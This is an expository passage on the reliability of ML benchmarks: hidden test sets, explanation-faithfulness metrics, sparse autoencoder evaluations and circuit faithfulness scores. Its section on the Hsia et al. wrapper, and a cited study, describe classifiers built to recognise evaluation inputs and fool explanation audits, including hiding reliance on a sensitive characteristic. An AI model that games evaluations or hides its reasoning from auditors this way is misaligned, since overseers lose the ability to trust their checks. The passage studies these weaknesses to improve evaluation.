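Hiding the questions protects them from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Epoch finished the main part of FrontierMath in February 2025, and correcting the errors took more than 15 months. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks could leak more easily, but an outsider was able to audit them. Hidden sets also tend to be small when experts have to write every question. On Epoch's 20 hidden problems, each answer is worth five percentage points, and the score of a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would have a standard error of nearly ten points. Organisers could let independent reviewers see the questions while keeping them secret from contestants, which would allow much of the missing outside criticism but wouldn't make the sets any larger.

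Fresh questions stop models from repeating memorised answers, and harder ones leave room for the best models' scores to rise. Mathematics competitions supply free new problems, but only a few dozen at a time. In most other subjects, someone has to write and check the questions. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI has experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls resource-intensive. New questions also bring new mistakes. OpenAI found faults in at least 27% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 16% of the benchmark it was supposed to replace, though OpenAI searched more widely when it audited SWE-Bench Pro.

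Using several metrics makes it harder to win by exploiting one. But organisers then have to decide how to combine the results, which gives them more decisions to get wrong. In Hugging Face's example, two hypothetical models swap ranks depending on how the results are combined.

BLEU, the mathematics scorer and the narrow coding tests all mark down right answers that come in an unexpected form. Human judges are the best remedy, but they are expensive. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews (six for each of 138 problems) just to check the questions, and grading answers by hand would mean paying judges again for every model. People also miss faults, and each of the 82 faulty problems had got past three experts in 2024. When the judges are ordinary users, as on Chatbot Arena, a company can train a model to please them.

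Retiring a leaderboard is easy and stops a misleading number from spreading, but people still want to compare models. Hugging Face introduced a partial successor to its leaderboard in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), each benchmark can have its own leaderboard, which collects results from the pages where developers publish their models. The site keeps a history of every submission, so anyone can see when a score changed. But Hugging Face no longer runs every model itself, as it did for the original leaderboard to address scores that nobody could reproduce.

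Repairing a benchmark and rescoring the models is often a better use of effort than replacing it. Hugging Face changed only three lines of code to install its new mathematics scorer, although it then had to rescore thousands of models. AI systems have also made errors easier to find, as Epoch's review and OpenAI's second audit showed, but they still need human supervision. In OpenAI's audit, the agents and the researcher who checked their work found fewer than half as many lenient tests as the engineers did, and lenient tests are the ones that raise a model's score.

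## Can an explanation of a prediction score well without being a better explanation?

Scores on two standard proxies for the quality of an explanation can rise substantially while the explanations stay the same. People who explain neural networks rely on proxies because they can rarely check an explanation directly, whereas an engineer who doubts the answer key of a coding benchmark can read a program and work out whether it is correct.

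The explanations come from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a classifier that assigns the text "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. An attribution method gives every word a number, and people usually look at the words with the highest numbers, in this case "like", "acting", "is" and "great".

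There are many ways to score how much each word in a sentence contributed to a network's prediction. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly. A method called LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the sentence and fits a simple model to the results. Others use the network's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. These methods often highlight different words in the same sentence, so researchers wanted a way to choose between them.

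### Two scores based on deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together a benchmark of seven language data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those marks shows that an explanation looks right to people, but the network may have relied on something else. To measure faithfulness, they delete words and see what happens to the network's confidence. Let x be the whole text, r the highlighted words, y the label that the network predicts for x, and p its probability for that label. Then

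comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were nearly enough by themselves. In the film example, suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.4 on the leftover words "I this movie. The" and 0.8 on the highlighted ones. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3 and sufficiency is −0.1.

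On an ordinary network, these scores can distinguish a serious method from guesswork. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for words highlighted at random. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.13. DeYoung and colleagues still called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and preferred "results board" to "leaderboard".

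### A model that notices missing words

Suppose a network's confidence is 0.9 on whole sentences but drops to 0.5 whenever words are missing. Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, is then 0.4 whether a method highlights "great" or "the". Sufficiency, the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, would reveal the problem because it is also 0.4, and lower is better on that metric. A comparison with random highlighting would reveal it too, since random highlighting also gets a comprehensiveness of 0.4.

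A network that can tell highlighted words from leftovers can do well on both scores. If its confidence is 1 on the highlighted words and 0 on the leftovers, comprehensiveness is 0.9 and sufficiency is −0.1, the best possible values for a network whose confidence on the whole sentence is 0.9. Subtracting one definition from the other shows why this works:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(y | r alone) − p(y | x without r).

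The combined score depends only on the network's outputs for two fragments that no user would normally give it, and not on its output for the whole sentence.

Hsia and colleagues built a program that exploits this and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise the kind of text it receives. For film reviews there are five kinds: a whole review, the words highlighted for a positive or a negative prediction, and the text that remains when either set of words is removed. The original classifier handles whole reviews, so the prediction and explanation don't change. When the detector recognises words highlighted for "positive", the program reports full confidence in "positive", and when it recognises the text that remains without those words, the program reports zero confidence in "positive".

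Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and always highlighted the top 10% of the text. One of their methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps the original definition, so lower sufficiency is better.

| Data and highlighting method | Comprehensiveness without and with the wrapper | Sufficiency without and with the wrapper |
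|---|---|---|
| Films: attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Films: integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Films: LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ: attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| BoolQ: integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| BoolQ: LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| BoolQ: random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifiers' performance on whole texts stayed the same to the last reported digit. The detector recognised whole texts 99% of the time, averaged over all the data sets and methods, so a few predictions and explanations may have changed. Sufficiency barely changed on the film reviews because the classifier already gave its predictions on whole reviews a probability near 1, which makes the best possible value about 0.

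Random highlighting uses no information about the classifier, yet with the wrapper it beat all the unwrapped methods on BoolQ by a wide margin. (The paper also lists scores for random highlighting on film reviews, but they are identical to the BoolQ ones. A sufficiency of −0.12 is impossible for a classifier that is nearly certain about whole reviews, so this is probably a copying error.)

The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. In a 2023 version of the paper, it was right only 77.5% of the time on reports of medical trials with gradient highlighting, but comprehensiveness still rose from 0.15 to 0.61.

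The wrapper proves that a near-perfect score doesn't require a better explanation, but not that any published score came about this way. The trick also requires contestants to control the classifier, which ERASER allows because it compares classifiers together with their explanations. If organisers fixed the classifier and accepted only highlighted words, contestants couldn't add a wrapper, but they could still search for the words whose removal most disrupts its prediction. Hsia and colleagues add that a detector might fail if the fragments looked like natural text.

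They set a demanding standard for benchmarks: people who try hard to raise the score within the rules should end up making real improvements. They think ImageNet met this standard, because lowering the error required real advances in computer vision. On this view, calling the wrapper cheating does not defend the benchmark, because a benchmark's purpose is to encourage people to raise the score.

### A score designed to catch empty explanations

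Some classifiers have two parts, one that selects words or punctuation from the text and another that predicts from that selection alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard this design as inherently faithful because we know what the second part used. But the first part can classify the text itself and encode the answer in its selection, for example by picking a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

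EVAL-X, a set of scores that another team proposed in 2021, is supposed to catch this. It uses a separate network, the evaluator, trained to label texts with random words missing. The evaluator receives only the picked words. It wasn't trained on the code, so it should do badly on a bare comma. Hsia and colleagues count a code as caught if the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10% below the classifier's.

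The simpler of the two methods that got past EVAL-X takes the classifier's prediction and then picks the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With one word the evaluator was right 61.5% of the time, and with five words 77.6%, so EVAL-X detected these versions. With ten words it was right 83.7% of the time, just within the limit, and with 100 words 92.4%, almost equal to the classifier's 92.5%.

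The second way is to use the evaluator itself to choose the explanation. Anyone with access to it can search for a single word that makes it output the desired label, and that word will pass EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access, by training four imitations of the evaluator and combining their votes. The resulting explanations passed once they were about 50 words long.

I think the simpler trick is more informative because the words it picks are often good evidence for the label. A review full of words typical of positive reviews probably is positive, and the evaluator is right to classify it that way. But the trick picks the words without looking at how the classifier reached its prediction. EVAL-X therefore measures whether the words justify the label, which Hsia and colleagues say was its designers' main concern. It lacks construct validity as a test of whether the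 classifier used those words.

### Two earlier attempts at repair

Before these scores existed, people often judged image explanations by eye. A saliency map colours the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's prediction, and a map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the old. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

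Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training and uses no information from the network. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions quickly disappeared.

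The checks gave researchers a reason to reject a method that visual inspection would have passed. They can't show that a method is right, since a map could change with the weights and still always be wrong. Critics also doubt that failing a check always shows that a method ignores the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed when networks were trained to label only one of several objects in each image, so that a good map should highlight that object. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It also criticizes the original tests for ignoring whether contributions were positive or negative. That criticism is only partly fair, because Adebayo and colleagues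 reported correlations both with and without the signs.

The other repair addresses networks that react badly to missing information by training a new network on inputs with information removed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost came from the pictures looking unfamiliar, and only 13 from lost information. An ordinary network, with no wrapper, behaved like the one that drops to 0.5 whenever words are missing, but to a greater degree.

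Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. A bigger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than random at finding the important pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. The test takes a lot of computation, since the researchers trained five networks for each combination of method, data set and share of pixels removed.

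Retraining also produces a new network, which may use different pixels from the one that needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Redundancy is another difficulty, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raised ROAR scores by blurring the attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, it improved the score in 78 of 81. Many of the gains were small.

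The reason seems to be the shape of the hole. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71.0% accuracy after half the pixels were deleted at random, but 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, but a large hole may remove the whole bird. A blurred map produces more compact holes. This may have helped the methods that did best in ROAR, since averaging tends to smooth a map, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary SmoothGrad also averages noisy estimates and did worse than a single estimate.

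### Newer scores still disagree

The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that ROAR, ROAD and two deletion-based scores rank explanation methods differently. It also cites an experiment in which Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method, beat leading methods on existing scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that a method ranked first by one score often comes last by another, and recommends reporting several scores and their disagreements.

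Disagreement doesn't have to mean that one of the scores is broken. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 that "superb and never boring" is positive, and two methods each highlight one word:

| Highlighted word | Confidence on that word alone | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

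Both explanations are true of the classifier, but they score differently on the two metrics. "Superb" scores better on sufficiency because that word alone is enough for the prediction, while "never" scores better on comprehensiveness because without it the review calls the film boring.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity (which compares the output changes an attribution predicts with the actual changes). They analyse eight scores and conclude that highlighted words have no definite meaning on their own. The words might mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough", and any score has to be based on one reading or the other. They argue that the choice should depend on how the explanation will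 be used. This is more helpful than searching for one correct score, but it leaves a general leaderboard of attribution methods with no obvious ranking.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a narrower fault. It argues that deletion scores can be unfair when methods remove different amounts of information, and it corrects for the amount. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it isn't designed for a model that treats fragments specially.

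*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) offers a way to check in advance whether a score for language models' explanations of their own answers can be manipulated. It calls a score gameable at a given level if a model could reach that level even when what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affects its answers. One existing test changes something in the input, keeps the cases where the change affected the answer, and counts how often the explanation mentions it. A model that mentions everything gets a perfect score, so the test is completely gameable. Organisers could look for a proof that a score is gameable before they adopt it, although failing to find one wouldn't make the score safe.

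Reporting several scores makes it harder to score well by accident, but Hsia and colleagues' wrapper improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BoolQ. Choosing a score to suit the use doesn't remove the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by swapping the applicant's details for those of an approved reference profile and seeing how the predicted risk changes. The resulting mix of details may not resemble any real application. Hsia and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a wrapper used unfamiliar inputs of this kind to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive characteristic from LIME and a similar method. An auditor who saw only the explanations and their scores could miss this reliance, so they would also need to examine the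 lender's program.

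## Did better scores make sparse autoencoders more useful?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand, unlike an attribution method, which points to parts of the input. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs that score better than the original. There is only limited evidence that the better scores made SAEs more useful, and in one case the design with better scores was harder to understand.

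### A dictionary and its two scores

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular theory is that each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and that the model fits in more concepts than it has numbers by letting these directions overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover the directions in two steps:

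z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z, with one value for each entry in a dictionary. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so most entries are inactive at any moment. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active entry's direction by its value and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

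‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes the values in z towards 0, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so they have to work out after training what an entry in z stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

One standard score, L0, is the average number of active entries. A low L0 is supposed to make the dictionary easier to understand, and researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200. The other, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts the next word when the reconstruction replaces its real activations:

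loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss (lower is better), H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when all the activations are set to 0. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the score is (2.8 − 10)/(2.5 − 10) = 0.96. That score is nearly perfect even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 12%, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

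Both scores are proxies, since nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they lacked "a gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary. They used the training loss as a proxy, but chose the weight of the penalty based on which features were most useful in later analysis. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited entries could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time. Such a dictionary could have a separate entry for every list of activations, which would explain nothing.

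### How "short" absorbs "starts with s"

Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that start with s and another for the word "short". The "short" entry can also take over the "starts with s" direction:

| Word | Active entries if the concepts stay separate | Active entries after absorption |
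|---|---|---|
| sun | "starts with s" | "starts with s" |
| short | "starts with s" and "short" | "short" |

Absorption improves L0 without changing the reconstruction, but it leaves the "starts with s" entry inactive for a word that starts with s.

Training favours absorption because it lowers the penalty. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has length 1. With separate entries, reconstructing "short" takes a value of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 2 (ignoring λ). With a single entry along the diagonal between them, it takes a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

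Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only with another, present 25% of the time. The SAE absorbed the common feature into the rare one's entry. For this pair, perfect absorption improves sparsity by a sixth, cutting the average number of active entries from 0.30 to 0.25, but it also makes the common feature's entry miss a fifth of the cases it should detect.

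They found the "short" example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. One entry responded to most words that start with s, but not to "short". Another entry, for "short", pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with s" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. Switching off the "short" entry made the model far worse at naming the word's first letter than switching off any other entry did. When the researchers removed the "starts with s" part of the entry's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

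Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure covers only first letters and probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several entries share the absorbed property. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate the "starts with s" entry would see nothing wrong, since the words that the entry misses don't appear there. These gaps matter little for spelling but would matter a lot if someone relied on a single entry to detect deception.

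A sparse autoencoder can also score better on sparsity by merging unrelated concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two entries to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one, so it has a better L0 even though it no longer represents "blue" separately.

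### A better penalty with worse features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to improve the L1 penalty, which has the side effect of making active entries weaker than they should be. The researchers replaced it with

(A/B) tanh(Bz),

where A and B are constants. For values of z near 0, this rises as steeply as an L1 penalty with weight A, but for large values it is almost flat. With A and B both equal to 1, raising an entry's value from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the L1 penalty but only about 0.004 to the new one. Strongly active entries therefore have little reason to shrink.

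The new SAEs had a better combination of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many more entries were active very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. L0 doesn't reveal this because it is an average. An L0 of 50 could come from 50,000 entries each active on one input in 1,000, or from 500 entries each active on one in ten.

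The team varied both constants and tried small changes to the design, but couldn't fix the problem and dropped the idea. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn use the episode to argue that interpretability needs more direct inspection. In this case, they write, inspection showed "that we had been led astray" by summary numbers. Anthropic published the experiment as an informal note and gave no figures for how much harder the features were to interpret. Still, the researchers were reporting the failure of their own idea and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

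### SAEBench

SAEBench was an attempt to replace the two standard scores with a broader set. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 entries each, and ran eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparsity and loss recovered | The two standard scores |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe an entry well enough to predict which texts activate it |
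| Sparse probing | Whether one to five entries are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text |
| Feature absorption | Whether the entries for first letters miss words they should respond to |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some entries removes dangerous knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
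| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off the entries for gender stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the entries for one profession harms the recognition of that profession only |

Designs that did well on the standard scores often did less well on the others. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, so the smaller ones have to cover broad concepts by themselves. At a given sparsity, it reconstructed activations less well than two simpler designs, TopK and BatchTopK, so a researcher who looked only at the standard scores would have rejected it. But at the usual levels of sparsity, it was the best design on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP).

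Dictionary size had mixed effects too. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss and had entries that were easier to describe. But absorption got worse with size, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs did worse on SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the standard scores don't reliably lead to better practical performance. This is true if "practical" means performance on the other evaluations, but several of those are also proxies, and the paper calls sparse probing and absorption diagnostic. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also didn't appear in a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues sensibly avoid combining the eight results into one score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

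### An audit of the evaluations

A broader set of evaluations helps only if the evaluations work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations of general quality, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. Chanin led the absorption study and is one of SAEBench's creators, so the criticism comes from someone with a stake in the benchmark's success.

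He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If those scores have a standard deviation of s, single scores from two SAEs must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. He then trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each to test whether the evaluations could distinguish similar SAEs.

For a third test, he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure how closely each dictionary matched the true directions. He trained 35 SAEs on these data and calculated the rank correlation between their scores and their true quality. He could run this test only for sparse probing, SCR and TPP, because automated interpretability requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model.

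The table gives results for sparse probing with one entry, and for SCR and TPP with ten entries switched off. The artificial data had one version of sparse probing, so its correlations appear in both rows.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | Separated the similar SAEs? | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Yes, slightly | 0.48 to 0.70 |
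| Sparse probing, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 | No | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Yes, slightly | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | No | – |
| SCR | 0.174 | 0.031 | No | 0.65 |
| TPP | 0.025 | about 0.04 | No | −0.03 |

The smallest reliable difference between TPP scores is larger than the average TPP score, and the scores have almost no correlation with true quality. The correlation was higher when more entries were switched off, but it was higher still for features that the dictionaries were too small to cover. With 50 or more entries switched off, every SAE's TPP score fell as training went on.

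SCR looks better in the table, but it ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 entries switched off instead of ten, its correlation with true quality fell to −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even with ten, scores fell for two of the four SAEs that Chanin followed through a longer training run. He recommends that researchers stop using both evaluations.

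This weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, because SCR and TPP were two of the five evaluations where it had scored best. It still leads on RAVEL and sparse probing, which did better in the audit, and on absorption, which Chanin left out because it tests for one specific fault.

The audit raises more general doubts about progress in SAE design, which mostly consists of small changes tested against the previous version. On several evaluations, including the older form of sparse probing with one entry, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who trained each variant once would probably have published a winner chosen by chance. The selection on noise that Manheim and Garrabrant describe can therefore mislead SAE researchers even when nobody tunes to the benchmark.

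Sparse probing with 113 data sets was the most reliable evaluation overall, but it doesn't test whether the decoder's directions are correct. When Chanin shuffled those directions, so that each entry contributed the wrong thing to the reconstruction, the sparse probing score stayed at 0.881 because it depends only on which entries are active. The automated interpretability score didn't reflect the damage either, for the same reason, while RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone who wants to use an SAE to change a model's behaviour would therefore also need an evaluation like RAVEL. An SAE with random weights also scored 0.745 on sparse probing, which is high for a dictionary that has learned nothing.

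Chanin helped develop the artificial data, which represent concepts as directions that add together. If real models store some concepts differently, an evaluation could pass this test and still give misleading results. SCR's correlations also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of the artificial model. This is another reason to distrust SCR, but it means that one set of artificial data can't settle how well an evaluation works. The training tests all used one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

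### Simpler methods did better

Comparing SAEs with each other can't show whether they are worth using at all. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model, which means making it bring a concept into its answers. The tests used Gemma 2 models of two sizes and samples of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of Gemma Scope entries.

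A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

where a, b and c are the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the total 0, so a method can't win by repeating the concept in gibberish.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task, and did worse at both than a very simple method. That method averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept and had a language model write the ones containing the concept. At their quoted price of less than $0.00006 per example, the training data for a concept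 cost less than a cent.

Other comparisons gave similar results. Chanin cites a 2025 study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, the source of the 113 data sets. They found that classifiers built on SAE entries did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, even with scarce data or unreliable labels, where SAEs might have been expected to help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar on a safety-related detection task, and announced in the title of its 2025 report that it was "deprioritising SAE research". In the absorption study, no SAE entry identified first letters as well as a simple trained classifier. On RAVEL, a method trained for the task with labelled examples scored 0.87 in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, while the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71 in Chanin's audit.

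SAEs did beat one baseline in SAEBench. A classifier that used a single number from the activations was right 65% of the time, and one that used a single entry from an SAE did significantly better, whichever SAE it came from. SAEs seem to break up activations into more meaningful parts, even if a classifier that can use all the activations doesn't need those parts.

### What defenders reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench counted labelling errors as failures of the SAEs. A language model had labelled each entry after reading texts that activate it. If a label was wrong, steering with that entry would fail to produce the labelled concept, even if the entry represented another concept well.

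They matched entries to concepts using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for entries that were active on most posts with a particular tag and mainly on those posts. They then dropped rare tags, as well as entries that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. The selected entries steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still not as well as prompting.

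This is good evidence that poor labels made SAEs look worse than they are. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only entries that matched a tag well and seemed likely to work, while AxBench sampled its concepts without such a filter. Their result shows that some entries are good for steering, but it doesn't show that an SAE has a good entry for every concept a user wants. Their method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

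They also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for comparing ways of intervening inside a model, but a user who just wants a poem about baseball should still use a prompt. Prompting may be less suitable for stopping a model from doing something. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs offered the best available trade-offs for preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code.

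Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs don't find a unique or complete set of concepts, but think they may still be useful if researchers choose the dictionary size to suit the task. Karvonen and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't directly capture the insights researchers get from studying dictionary entries by hand.

All the comparisons with simple methods start from a concept somebody has already named, which suits methods that learn from labelled examples. An SAE might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for, which a classifier trained on known labels can't do. This is probably the best remaining argument for SAEs, but researchers would have to confirm each discovery in some other way. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed share only about 30% of their features.

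## Do scores for circuits reward the right circuits?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. This test shares a weakness with the scores based on deleting words from a sentence, because both run the network under conditions that never occur in ordinary use.

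### Switching off the rest of the network

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million weights. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it by hand to a few groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

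To test such a circuit, a researcher runs the network on the sentence and overwrites the activity of every component outside the circuit. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average activity over many sentences, or its activity on a counterfactual sentence, which is similar but has a different right answer. The components inside the circuit go on computing with whatever they receive. The usual score is

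faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how well the network does the task. For IOI, it is the network's raw output score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. m(N) is this difference for the whole network, m(C) is the difference when only the circuit is left intact, and m(∅) is the difference when the researcher has overwritten everything.

Suppose the whole network has a lead of 3. Overwriting everything with activity from the counterfactual sentence makes the other name score higher, so the lead becomes −3. A circuit with a lead of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9, and one that matches the network's lead of 3 has a faithfulness of 1. A circuit with a lead of 9 has a faithfulness of 2, and it favours the right answer more strongly than the network it is supposed to explain. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push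 against the right answer.

### The replacement helps to define the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had removed components in the same way. Miller's team then retested the IOI circuit with a simpler score that leaves out m(∅). When Wang's team overwrote whole components with averages at particular word positions, the circuit kept 87% of the network's lead. When Miller's team overwrote individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, even though this version most closely matched the circuit Wang's team had proposed. Overwriting every word position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave results below 0%.

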